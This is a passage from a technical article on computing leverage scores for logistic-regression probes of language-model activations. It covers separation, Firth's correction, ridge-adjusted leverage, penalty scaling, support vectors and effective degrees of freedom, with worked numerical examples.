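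Candès and Sur tested each dataset by solving a linear program. It maximises the sum of the signed scores, Σ y_i(b₀ + x_iᵀb), with labels coded ±1, while keeping every signed score non-negative and every coefficient between −1 and 1. If the only solution is zero, the data overlap.

Activation vectors are not Gaussian, and some have much larger norms than others. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the threshold to elliptical distributions, in which each vector has a random length as well as a random direction. The formula keeps its form, but it requires the distribution of a single coordinate to converge as the dimension grows. Tang and Ye say it may fail for log-normal data, which have a very heavy tail. It is therefore safer to treat the curve as a rough guide to how many prompts a probe would need, and to test the actual activations for separation.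 Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, warn that the linear programs for this test can be slow for large n or d, and point to an implementation in the R package detectseparation.

### How often real activations are separable

Gao and colleagues tested whether real hidden states were linearly separable, using a method that needs less computation. For six datasets and 28 layers each, they standardised the activations and trained a linear support vector machine, another linear classifier, with very weak regularisation. They counted a layer as separable if at least one of three settings gave no training errors. By this measure, 152 of 168 cases (90.5%) were separable: all 28 layers for sarcastic headlines, 26 each for sentiment, facts about cities and hate speech, 24 for common claims, and 22 for CounterFact, a set of true and false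 factual statements. A perceptron, a simpler algorithm that corrects one mistake at a time, reached zero errors within 2,000 passes in 144 cases.

Some runs produced convergence warnings, so the paper treats the test as a diagnostic and not as proof. A classifier with no training errors has found a separating hyperplane whether or not its optimizer converged, but one that still makes errors may have stopped too soon, so the true number of separable layers is probably at least 152. The results table doesn't give the number of training prompts or name the model, so readers can't compare the figures with the Candès–Sur curve or tell how many of these layers had d above n.

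### Leverage on separated data

If the data are separated but the rank of X is below n, software may still return a β, and the leverage formula will give different scores for different prompts. Those scores depend on when the optimizer stopped. To see how strongly, suppose the five observations used earlier to illustrate damping are all labelled 1 and the model has no intercept. Every positive slope classifies them correctly, so the slope grows without limit. The table shows Newton's method starting from a slope of zero.

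| Newton steps | Slope | h at x = 0.5 | h at x = 1 | h at x = 2 | h at x = 4 | h at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.01 | < 0.001 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

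The observation with the highest leverage changes at every step, although the data and the formula stay the same. It is the one at x = 8 after one step and the one at x = 0.5 after five. Each of the other three has the highest leverage once in between.

The pattern is similar with more features. As β grows along a separating direction, each weight shrinks roughly exponentially with the size of the prompt's score, so leverage moves towards the prompts nearest the boundary. Total leverage stays equal to the number of columns, and no prompt's leverage can exceed 1. If training continued indefinitely, about as many prompts as there are columns would usually end up with leverage near 1, and the others near 0.

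Software doesn't always warn the user when an estimate should be infinite. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a logistic model of team strength to 262 basketball games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength should be minus infinity. The standard fitting function in R reported −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, the output gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than a team that had won 13 of its 17 games.

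Three situations are therefore possible for an unpenalized fit.

| Data | Estimate | Leverages |
|---|---|---|
| Labels overlap | Exists | Differ between prompts, with a fixed fit behind them |
| Labels separated, rank of X below n | Does not exist | Differ, but depend on when the optimizer stopped |
| Rank of X equal to n (usual once d ≥ n − 1, with an intercept) | Does not exist | 1 for every prompt at every step |

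The probes in Tsatsos, Jalal-Kamali and *Before the Choice* all have d well above n, so they belong in the last row unless many of their activation vectors are duplicates or otherwise dependent. The dataset of Wang and colleagues has up to 80,000 sentences, far too many for that row. Whether it belongs in the first or second row depends on how well a linear boundary can separate grammatical sentences from altered ones.

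### Symptoms

The most direct check needs no fitted model. One computes the rank of X, including the column of ones if there is an intercept, and compares it with n. If only the output of a leverage calculation is available, there are other signs to look for:

- The scores sum to n. In a usable calculation they sum to the number of independent columns, which is smaller.
- The scores agree to many decimal places, or some lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. The software has probably inverted a singular matrix, and sorting the scores would put the prompts in order of their rounding errors.
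- Some scores are exactly 0 and most of the rest are 1. A fitted probability has rounded to 1, which makes the weight zero. In double precision this happens at a logit of about 37, and in single precision at about 17.
- The probe classifies every training prompt correctly, and its coefficients keep growing as the optimizer runs. This indicates separation. Refitting with a stricter stopping rule will then change the ranking.
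- Coefficients have enormous standard errors, as in the basketball example.
- Standardized residuals or Cook's distances are infinite, undefined or implausibly large, because both divide by a power of 1 − h_i.

The last symptom has an instructive counterpart in least squares. If H = I, each fitted value equals its response, so the residual e_i is 0. The formula for the prediction error after deletion, e_i/(1 − h_i), becomes 0/0. *Ridge Regularization* (2020), a review of the method, notes that the formula appears to break down here, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives its limit. With a small ridge penalty λ, the numerator and the denominator both contain λ as a factor. The factor cancels, and letting λ go to zero gives

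y_i − ŷ_(−i) = [(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]_i / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_ii

where ŷ_(−i) is the prediction for observation i from the smallest β that fits all the others exactly. Take two observations with activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) and responses 1 and 3. Both have leverage 1. The formula gives deletion errors of −0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, and refitting by hand confirms them. So removing one observation can matter more than removing another even when their leverages are identical.

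This repair doesn't apply directly to unpenalized logistic regression, because on separated data β has no finite limit as the penalty goes to zero. At any finite β, the residual y_i − p_i is nonzero but 1 − h_i is exactly zero, so the one-step deletion formula divides a nonzero number by zero. The formula approaches 0/0 only as further training shrinks the residual towards zero.

Statisticians have built other influence measures for data with many predictors. According to *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016), Cook's distance and its relatives don't apply to such data because they rest on ordinary least squares. *High-dimensional influence measure* (2013) replaces Cook's distance with an observation's effect on the correlation between each predictor and the response. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) develops a version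 of Cook's distance for sparse regression, where most coefficients are zero. A ridge-penalised probe generally has no zero coefficients and is fitted to all predictors together, so these measures don't describe a prompt's influence on the probe itself.

### Why the pseudoinverse doesn't help

When software cannot invert XᵀWX, replacing the inverse with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, removes the error but leaves the scores at 1. With the pseudoinverse, H is the projection onto the span of the columns of A, and the proof above shows that this projection is the identity.

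The sum of the leverages also shows that they all equal 1 at rank n, because n numbers that are each at most 1 can sum to n only if every one is 1. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for $\ell_p$ Subspace Approximation* (2026), a paper on summarising large datasets by a few of their rows, includes a short proof that leverages computed with the pseudoinverse sum to the rank.

In practice, a pseudoinverse routine may return leverage scores below 1. Such routines treat very small singular values as zero, and if the cut-off removes directions that the data contain, the computed rank drops below n. This is more likely when the routine works on XᵀWX, whose singular values are the squares of those of A. A relative cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵ on XᵀWX removes directions whose singular value in A is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the largest. On separated data, the weights differ by many orders of magnitude, which can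 push directions below that limit. The resulting ranking depends on the cut-off, so an auditor should vary the cut-off and check whether the order changes.

Taking the weights from a penalized probe doesn't help either. The fit is finite and well defined, but the weights are still positive, which is all the proof requires of them.

### What Firth's correction does

Firth's correction, a standard remedy for separation, maximises the log-likelihood plus a penalty of ½ log|XᵀWX|, where the bars denote the determinant. As β grows and the weights in W shrink, the determinant falls to zero and the penalty goes to minus infinity, which stops β from diverging. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the estimate is finite whenever the columns of X are linearly independent.

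For separated data with rank below n, Firth's correction gives a fit that is unique in practice, so the leverages no longer depend on how long the optimizer ran. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz tested the method in simulations with 2,000 examples and up to 0.6 times as many features. Firth's estimates were close to the true coefficients on average when the ordinary estimate existed, and finite but usually too small when it didn't. The approximation they fitted to their results implies coefficients of about 41% of their true size when d/n = 0.5, the true model has no intercept, and the true logit has a standard deviation of 5. The leverages still sum to the number of columns, so the correction does not reduce crowding.

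When X is square and has full rank, the correction gives a finite fit that ignores the activations altogether. To derive this, start from the equation that the estimate satisfies. The derivative of w_i with respect to prompt i's logit is w_i(1 − 2p_i), so the derivative of the penalty with respect to β is Σ h_i(½ − p_i)x_i. Adding the derivative of the log-likelihood and setting the total to zero gives

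Σ_i [y_i − p_i + h_i(½ − p_i)] x_i = 0

With d = n and no separate intercept, every h_i is 1. The n vectors x_i are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if every bracket is zero:

y_i − p_i + ½ − p_i = 0, hence p_i = (y_i + ½)/2

The fitted probability is 3/4 for every prompt labelled 1 and 1/4 for every prompt labelled 0. The fit would give the same values if the activations were random noise.

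When X is square and invertible, |XᵀWX| equals |X|² times the product of the weights, so Firth's penalty, ½ log|XᵀWX|, is a constant plus ½ Σ log w_i. Since w_i = p_i(1 − p_i), the penalty has the same effect as adding half an observation with label 1 and half an observation with label 0 at each prompt. A prompt labelled 1 then has 1.5 positive observations out of 2, so its fitted probability is 3/4. For a prompt labelled 0, it is 1/4. Every prompt therefore has a leverage of 1 and a raw residual of 1/4 in absolute value, so neither measure can rank the prompts.

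Firth's penalty is undefined when d > n. XᵀWX is then a d × d matrix of rank at most n, so its determinant is zero and the log determinant is minus infinity at every β. One could replace the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. If X has rank n, that product equals |XXᵀ| times the product of the weights, and the fitted probabilities are again 3/4 and 1/4, but infinitely many β now produce them. A ridge penalty lets one add λI to XᵀWX, whereas Firth's correction changes only the fitted probabilities and leaves the hat matrix equal to the identity.

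## How to compute ridge-adjusted leverage

The pseudoinverse and Firth's correction both leave the hat matrix a projection, so every prompt still has a leverage of 1 once the activations span all n dimensions. With a ridge penalty, the hat matrix is no longer a projection, and leverage can differ between prompts. Most probes are already trained with this penalty, so ridge-adjusted leverage describes the probe the researcher has.

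### From the penalized Hessian to a score

The second derivative (Hessian) of the penalized loss is XᵀWX + λI. It has an inverse whenever λ is positive, however large d is. Newton's method, with the same working response z as before, now gives

β_new = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWz

This is the earlier weighted least-squares step with a ridge regression in place of the ordinary one. *High Dimensional Classification with combined Adaptive Sparse PLS and Logistic Regression* (2015) uses the procedure for data with more predictors than observations. The hat matrix of the final step is

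H(λ) = W^(1/2)X(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀW^(1/2)

and its diagonal holds the ridge-adjusted leverages:

h_i(λ) = w_i x_iᵀ(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹x_i

The weights come from the ridge fit at the same λ.

The score is still a rate of change, because the earlier derivation holds with XᵀWX + λI in place of XᵀWX. A score of 0.4 means that a small change in prompt i's label changes p_i by about 40% of that amount.

However, H(λ) is not a projection. Let τ_k be the eigenvalues of W^(1/2)XXᵀW^(1/2), and u_k the matching eigenvectors. Then

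h_i(λ) = Σ_k u_ik² τ_k/(τ_k + λ)

Each direction's contribution is multiplied by τ_k/(τ_k + λ), which is near 1 when τ_k is much larger than λ and near 0 when τ_k is much smaller. Without a penalty, all these factors are 1, and every leverage is 1 because the squared entries u_ik² sum to 1 for each prompt. Adding a penalty lowers every factor, and therefore every leverage, below 1. Prompts whose activations lie mostly in weak directions have the lowest leverage.

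Published formulas place the weights differently. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, put all of W on the right-hand side of the product, which makes the matrix asymmetric but leaves its diagonal the same. *Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty ridge regression* (2020) omits the outer weights, so each diagonal entry of its hat matrix needs multiplying by w_i.

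### The n-by-n form

With 4,096 coordinates, XᵀWX + λI is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, even if there are only 450 prompts. A smaller matrix gives the same scores. Let A = W^(1/2)X and K = AAᵀ = W^(1/2)XXᵀW^(1/2), which is n × n. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(AᵀA + λI)Aᵀ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)

Moving the two bracketed matrices to the opposite sides and multiplying by A on the left gives

H(λ) = K(K + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(K + λI)⁻¹

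so that

h_i(λ) = 1 − λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii

Forming XXᵀ takes on the order of n²d operations, and inverting K + λI takes on the order of n³. For 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the total is about 0.9 billion operations, compared with roughly 76 billion when working with the d × d matrix. K + λI is also numerically safe to invert, because all its eigenvalues are at least λ.

The weights change with λ, so each new penalty requires a new K and inverse. XXᵀ doesn't depend on the weights or λ. *Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty ridge regression* uses this to try many penalties and cross-validation folds while computing the products that involve all d coordinates only once.

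When n is larger than d, the d × d form is the better choice. Wang and colleagues' training set has up to 80,000 sentences. At 80,000, storing K in double precision would take about 51 gigabytes, while XᵀWX would take about 0.13 gigabytes at a width of 4,096.

### The intercept

Most software doesn't penalize the intercept, so the matrix added to XᵀWX is λI with the intercept's diagonal entry set to zero. Shifting the activations separates the problem into two parts, which avoids having to write out the larger matrix.

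Let π_i = w_i/Σ_j w_j, and let x̄ = Σ_j π_j x_j be the weighted mean activation. Replacing each x_i by x_i − x̄ changes the intercept but leaves β, the penalty and the fitted probabilities alone. After the shift, the weighted sum of the activations is zero, so the Hessian has no cross terms between the intercept and the other coefficients. Its inverse is then two separate inverses, and

h_i(λ) = w_i/Σ_j w_j + w_i(x_i − x̄)ᵀ(X_cᵀWX_c + λI)⁻¹(x_i − x̄)

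where X_c holds the shifted activations. The intercept's share, w_i/Σ_j w_j, is largest for prompts with fitted probabilities near 0.5. As λ grows without limit, β goes to zero, all the weights become equal, and every leverage tends to 1/n.

The mean has to be weighted because the cross terms vanish only at the weighted mean. Many pipelines subtract the ordinary mean before training, which does no harm when the intercept is unpenalized but doesn't replace the weighted centring. *High Dimensional Classification with combined Adaptive Sparse PLS and Logistic Regression* uses the same weighted centring to remove the intercept from a later weighted regression.

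Some software does penalize the intercept. According to scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, the liblinear solver fits the intercept through a constant feature appended to each input, and penalizes that feature's coefficient like any other. One then adds 1 to every entry of XXᵀ (or the square of the `intercept_scaling` setting, if it isn't 1) and skips the centring.

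The whole calculation is short:

```
inputs:  X   activations exactly as the probe received them (n × d)
         β, b   fitted coefficients and intercept
         λ   penalty on the summed-loss scale

G ← X Xᵀ                              (reusable for every λ)
η ← Xβ + b
w ← σ(η) · σ(−η)                      (σ is the logistic function)

if there is an unpenalized intercept:
    π ← w / sum(w)
    a ← Gπ
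    G_ij ← G_ij − a_i − a_j + πᵀa     (centres at the weighted mean)
    base ← π
otherwise:
    base ← 0

K_ij ← √w_i · G_ij · √w_j
h_i ← base_i + 1 − λ · [(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii
```

Computing w as σ(η)σ(−η) rather than p(1 − p) keeps the weight accurate when p rounds to 1. If the activations have a large common mean, subtracting the ordinary mean before forming G avoids losing precision in the centring step. If training weighted some prompts more heavily in the loss, for instance to balance the classes, w_i must include that factor.

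### Three prompts worked by hand

Take three prompts whose activations are mutually orthogonal, with squared norms of 1, 4 and 100. The probe has no intercept, and λ = 1. Each prompt has an unpenalized leverage of 1 because the activations are linearly independent.

Let m be a prompt's margin, meaning its score x_iᵀβ with the sign reversed if its label is 0. A positive margin means that the probe classifies the prompt correctly. At the minimum, λβ = Σ_j (y_j − p_j)x_j. Taking the product with x_i removes every term except the prompt's own, since the activations are orthogonal, and leaves

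m = (s/λ)σ(−m)

where s is the squared norm. The left side rises with m and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, and it is positive. The probe therefore fits all three labels, whatever they are. For s = 4 the solution is m = 1.04, since 4 × σ(−1.04) is also about 1.04.

K is diagonal here, with entries ws, so each leverage is ws/(ws + λ). It can also be written in terms of the margin alone. Let q = σ(m), the fitted probability of the correct label. The weight is q(1 − q), and the equation for m says that (s/λ)(1 − q) = m. Hence ws/λ = qm, and

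h = qm/(1 + qm)

| Squared norm | Margin m | Probability of correct label q | Weight w | Leverage | Leverage if w were 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.193 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The prompt with the most confident prediction has the highest leverage because its large norm outweighs the damping described earlier. The weight of 0.032 still lowers its leverage from 0.96 to 0.76. In the five-point example, all the observations lay along one direction, so the others could constrain the fit at x = 8. Here no two prompts share a direction, so this prompt's probability of 0.97 is high only because of its own label, and would be 0.03 with the opposite label.

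The last column gives the leverage from an ordinary ridge regression with penalty 4λ, treating the labels as numbers. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) explains why this is a natural approximation. If fitting starts from β = 0, every fitted probability is initially 1/2 and every weight is 1/4, so the first step is exactly a rescaled ridge regression with penalty 4λ. The paper also argues that later steps stay close to multiples of a ridge solution when d is much larger than n and λ is not too large.

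That argument concerns the direction of β, but leverage also depends on the weights. Fixing them at 1/4 is accurate only when the fitted probabilities are near 1/2. For the prompt with squared norm 100, 1 − h is 0.24 with the actual weight and 0.04 with the fixed one. Deletion formulas divide by 1 − h, so using the fixed weight would inflate their results about sixfold.

### Putting λ on the right scale

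The λ in the formula is the coefficient from an objective that adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖β‖² to a summed loss. Probing papers write the objective in several other ways.

| Objective | Used by | λ in the leverage formula |
|---|---|---|
| C × summed loss + ½‖β‖² | scikit-learn | 1/C |
| Summed loss + (1/2γ)‖β‖² | Yuchi and colleagues | 1/γ |
| Mean loss + (λ′/2)‖β‖² | Gao and colleagues | nλ′ |
| Mean loss + α‖β‖² | Wang and colleagues | 2nα |

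In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) train probes to detect which of two numbers in a prompt is larger. They set γ = 1, so λ = 1, the same as scikit-learn's default. The untuned baseline of Gao and colleagues also has λ = 1. Its penalty looks far weaker because it is written as 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts, and has to be multiplied by n to give λ.

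The n in these conversions is the number of prompts used in each fit. Gao and colleagues fit probes with several values of λ′ on a training set and choose the value with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. They then refit on both sets and reduce λ′ in inverse proportion to the sample size, so the penalty stays the same on the summed-loss scale.

A mistake in the conversion changes every score. An auditor who overlooks a missing factor of ½, for example, uses half the correct λ and gets scores of 0.32, 0.61 and 0.87 for the three prompts above instead of 0.19, 0.44 and 0.76. Forgetting to multiply by n is worse. With 450 prompts, it makes λ 450 times too small, and the three scores become 0.991, 0.997 and 0.999. The auditor might then conclude that the ridge adjustment had failed to fix the problem.

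The written objective isn't always enough to determine λ. Wang and colleagues try values of α from 0.25 to 32, and with 80,000 training sentences their equation implies a λ between 40,000 and about 5 million. But they fit the probes with the SnapML library, which has its own regularization parameter. If that parameter applied to a summed loss with the factor of ½, the same values of α would mean a λ between 0.25 and 32.

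One can avoid the question by recovering λ from the fitted probe. At the minimum, every coordinate j satisfies

λ = Σ_i (y_i − p_i)x_ij / β_j

The ratio should be the same for every coordinate whose coefficient isn't close to zero. If it is, that shared value is the λ to use, whatever its name in the paper or the software. If the ratios differ, either the optimizer stopped early or the activations in X are scaled differently from those the probe was trained on.

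### Why standardizing changes the scores

Ridge-adjusted leverage depends on how the coordinates are scaled, unlike unpenalized leverage, which stays the same because rescaling leaves the span of the columns unchanged. The ridge penalty treats coefficients of the same size equally in every coordinate, but a coordinate with large values needs only a small coefficient to change the scores. The penalty therefore restricts the use of large coordinates less, and prompts that have unusual values in them get high leverage.

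Gao and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training set, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of penalty. Wang and colleagues do the same. *High Dimensional Classification with combined Adaptive Sparse PLS and Logistic Regression* leaves the data unscaled and multiplies the penalty on each squared coefficient by that coordinate's variance, which is equivalent.

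Standardizing the coordinates can change the leverages a lot. Suppose each of the three orthogonal activations lies along its own coordinate, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Dividing each coordinate by its root mean square over the three prompts gives every activation a squared norm of 3. After refitting with λ = 1, all three leverages are 0.38, so they no longer rank the prompts. Both sets of scores are correct because they describe different probes. An outlier in a coordinate where activations are typically large affects the raw probe much more than the standardized one.

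Leverage should be computed from the activations as the probe received them. A mistake is easy to make when the coefficients have been converted back to the original scale, as Gao and colleagues do to obtain a direction they can add to the model's activations. Raw activations and converted coefficients give the correct fitted probabilities, but the penalty matrix is no longer λ times the identity. Its diagonal entry for coordinate j becomes λs_j², where s_j is that coordinate's standard deviation. The recovery check above would detect this, because the ratio would vary across coordinates in proportion to s_j².

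Leverage also depends on the overall scale of the activations: doubling every activation has the same effect as dividing λ by 4. Yuchi and colleagues use γ = 1 at every layer without rescaling the hidden states, so the penalty is effectively weaker at layers with larger activations. Comparisons of leverage scores between such layers therefore reflect differences in scale as well as differences between prompts.

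### Letting the penalty go to zero

With W fixed, ridge-adjusted leverage approaches the unpenalized value of 1 as λ goes to zero, since K(K + λI)⁻¹ tends to the identity when K is invertible. But a smaller penalty also makes the probe more confident, which shrinks the weights in W and partly cancels the increase in leverage. The table shows how leverage changes with λ for the prompt with squared norm 1.

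| λ | Margin | Weight | Leverage | Leverage if w were 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.0052 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| 0.000001 | 11.4 | 0.00001 | 0.92 | 0.999996 |

For small λ, the leverage is close to m/(1 + m). The margin m grows only like the logarithm of 1/λ, so reaching a leverage of 0.99 would take a λ of about 10⁻⁴⁵. The three prompts' leverage scores do get closer together as λ shrinks, and at λ = 0.000001 they are 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94.

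When activations are not orthogonal, some leverages may go to 0 instead. The proof starts from an upper bound:

h_i(λ) ≤ w_i‖x_i‖² / (w_i‖x_i‖² + λ)

To derive the bound, we remove every prompt except i from the matrix XᵀWX + λI. Each removed term w_j x_j x_jᵀ is positive semidefinite, so the matrix gets smaller or stays the same in every direction, and x_iᵀ(·)⁻¹x_i gets larger or stays the same. The remaining matrix, w_i x_i x_iᵀ + λI, has x_i as an eigenvector with eigenvalue w_i‖x_i‖² + λ, which gives the bound. It is an equality when x_i is orthogonal to all the other activations. Otherwise, their overlap with x_i lowers prompt i's leverage.

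Computing the bound requires only the norm and fitted probability of each prompt. If the intercept is unpenalized, the bound uses the norm of x_i − x̄ instead and adds w_i/Σ_j w_j. The bound also implies that the leverage of prompt i must go to zero if w_i shrinks faster than λ.

For example, this happens with two prompts and a probe that has no intercept. Prompt A has activation (1, 0) and label 1, and prompt B has activation (−3, −1) and label 0.

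| λ | Margin of A | Margin of B | Leverage of A | Leverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.0004 |

At λ = 1, prompt B has four times the leverage of prompt A, but by λ = 0.1, A has more leverage than B. Any β that uses only the first coordinate classifies B with three times the margin of A, so once the probe classifies A confidently, B has little effect on the fit.

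*Logistic regression diagnostics in ridge regression* (Ozkale, Lemeshow and Sturdivant, 2018) proposes statistics for finding unusual observations under a ridge penalty, and concludes from an example and two simulation studies that the penalty reduces the influence of such observations. With fixed weights, a larger λ lowers every leverage, but a prompt's leverage can rise when the probe is refitted with the larger λ. Prompt B's leverage rises from 0.0004 to 0.45 as λ goes from 0.001 to 1.

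### Which prompts keep their leverage

The limit for separable data depends on the maximum-margin boundary, which is the one a hard-margin support vector machine uses. Among all β of length 1, the β for this boundary makes the smallest margin of any prompt as large as possible. We call this smallest margin γ. The prompts whose margin equals γ are nearest the boundary and are called support vectors.

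On separable data, the direction of the ridge fit approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. The length r of the fitted β grows without limit, because the loss can approach zero only if all the margins grow. The fitted β has the smallest summed loss of any vector of length r, since all such vectors have the same penalty. The maximum-margin vector of that length has a smallest margin of γr, so its loss is at most n·exp(−γr). A vector whose smallest margin is only μr, for a fixed μ below γ, has a loss of at least ½exp(−μr), which is larger once r is big enough. So the smallest margin of the ridge fit, divided by r, must tend to γ.

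The next step is to compare the weights with λ. Multiplying the condition λβ = Σ_j (y_j − p_j)x_j by β gives

λr² = Σ_j m_j σ(−m_j)

Once all the margins are positive, every term on the right is positive, so λr² is at least the term for the smallest margin, m_min. The weight w_i is at most σ(−m_i). Together these give

w_i/λ ≤ (2r²/m_min) · exp(−(m_i − m_min))

If prompt i is not a support vector, m_i − m_min grows in proportion to r, and the exponential shrinks much faster than r²/m_min grows. So w_i/λ goes to zero, and h_i(λ) does too, by the upper bound.

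For support vectors, the reverse usually happens. The coefficient of x_i in β is (y_i − p_i)/λ, and for a confident prediction its absolute value is nearly w_i/λ. If prompt i contributes to the maximum-margin solution, this coefficient grows with β as λ shrinks. When the activations are linearly independent, the leverages of all such prompts tend to 1, at the slow logarithmic rate above. Leverages computed with a very small penalty therefore separate the prompts that determine the maximum-margin boundary from those that don't, but are of little use for comparing prompts within either group.

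### When nearly every prompt is a support vector

In high dimensions, the group with leverage tending to zero may be almost empty. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction. When d is much larger than n, the share of prompts that are support vectors is approximately

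1 − √(2n/(πd)) · exp(−d/(2n))

Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, found that the threshold for every prompt to be a support vector is d = 2n log n for the same kind of data, using the natural logarithm. As n grows, the probability that all the prompts are support vectors tends to 1 above this threshold and to 0 below it. This is consistent with Buhot and Gordon's formula, which predicts less than one exception among the n prompts once d reaches 2n log n.

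For the probing experiments described earlier, the threshold gives:

| Experiment | Prompts n | Width d | 2n log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | 100 | 8,192 | 921 |
| Tsatsos | 450 | 3,584 to 5,120 | 5,498 |
| *Before the Choice* | 2,625 | 5,376 | 41,332 |

If the activations were Gaussian, all of Jalal-Kamali's prompts would be support vectors. For Tsatsos's study, the formula predicts about two prompts that are not support vectors at the smallest width and fewer than one at the largest. A binary probe with the same d and n as *Before the Choice* would be far below the threshold, and perhaps a fifth of its prompts would not be support vectors, though the formula is less reliable when d is only twice n.

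Ardeshir and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation, using six distributions, some discrete or heavy-tailed, with 400 trials for each setting. The threshold fell in nearly the same place for all six. But every simulation drew the coordinates independently and with equal variance, an assumption that real activations don't satisfy.

Hsu and colleagues allow unequal variances. If v_1, …, v_d are the variances of independent coordinates, they replace d by two effective dimensions:

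d₂ = (Σ_j v_j)² / Σ_j v_j²  and  d_∞ = Σ_j v_j / max_j v_j

Both d₂ and d_∞ equal d when the variances are equal, and are smaller otherwise. By their theorem, every prompt is very likely to be a support vector if d₂ is much larger than n and d_∞ is much larger than n log n. The second condition is hard to meet: if one direction carries 10% of the total variance, d_∞ is at most 10, however wide the model is. Standardizing the coordinates limits the variance of each one, but correlated coordinates can still combine into a dominant direction.

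The paper illustrates the difference with 32 training points and more than 32,000 trigonometric features. When the variance is spread fairly evenly across the features (d₂ ≈ 108, d_∞ ≈ 22), all 32 points are support vectors. When a few features hold most of the variance (d₂ ≈ 3.2, d_∞ ≈ 2.2), only 18 points are, even with the same number of features. The first case also shows that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, because d_∞ is well below 32 log 32 (about 111).

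So the nominal width of a residual stream is a poor guide to how many leverages will go to zero under a light penalty. Hsu and colleagues also give an exact test that makes no assumption about the distribution. Code the labels as +1 and −1, and compute

c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y

If XXᵀ is invertible and the probe has no intercept, every prompt is a support vector exactly when each c_i has the same sign as its label. Checking this takes one n × n linear solve with XXᵀ, which the leverage calculation has already produced. For prompts A and B above, c is (7, 2). B's label is −1 but its entry in c is positive, so at least one of the two prompts is not a support vector, which agrees with B's vanishing leverage.

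## How to choose the penalty and report effective degrees of freedom

A ridge penalty brings every leverage below 1, and λ controls how far. The sum of the leverages measures the overall effect. Without a penalty, the sum is the rank of X, which is the number of coefficients the data can determine. With a penalty it is smaller and usually not a whole number, and statisticians call it the effective degrees of freedom:

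df(λ) = trace H(λ) = Σ_i h_i(λ) = Σ_j σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ)

Here σ_j are the singular values of W^(1/2)X, so the σ_j² are the eigenvalues called τ_k in the previous section. A direction with σ_j² = 100λ adds 0.99 to the effective degrees of freedom, one with σ_j² = λ adds 0.5, and one with σ_j² = λ/100 adds 0.01. An unpenalized intercept adds exactly 1, and the σ_j are then computed from the activations centred at their weighted mean.

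The mean leverage is df(λ)/n, where df(λ) is the trace of the hat matrix. Du and Patil (2024), in *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations*, apply the same trace to linear ridge regression on features from pretrained networks and note that it cannot exceed the smaller of n and d. They define it using the derivatives of the fitted values with respect to the responses, so for a probe df(λ) is the sum of ∂p_i/∂y_i over the prompts.

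### Three ways to count

Let s_j = σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ) be the factor by which ridge shrinks direction j. Two other totals also go by the name of degrees of freedom: tr H² = Σ s_j², and tr(2H − H²) = Σ(2s_j − s_j²). Since s_j lies between 0 and 1,

tr H² ≤ tr H ≤ tr(2H − H²)

Without a penalty each s_j is 0 or 1, and all three equal the rank.

Cule and De Iorio (2012), in *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter*, explain the uses of tr H, tr H² and tr(2H − H²) in linear regression. tr H indicates how much fitting the model does. If the noise has variance v, the variances of the fitted values Hy sum to v·tr H², so tr H² is called the degrees of freedom for variance. The residuals are (I − H)y, and noise contributes v·[n − tr(2H − H²)] to their expected sum of squares. Dividing the residual sum of squares by n − tr(2H − H²) therefore estimates v, apart from the bias that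 shrinkage introduces.

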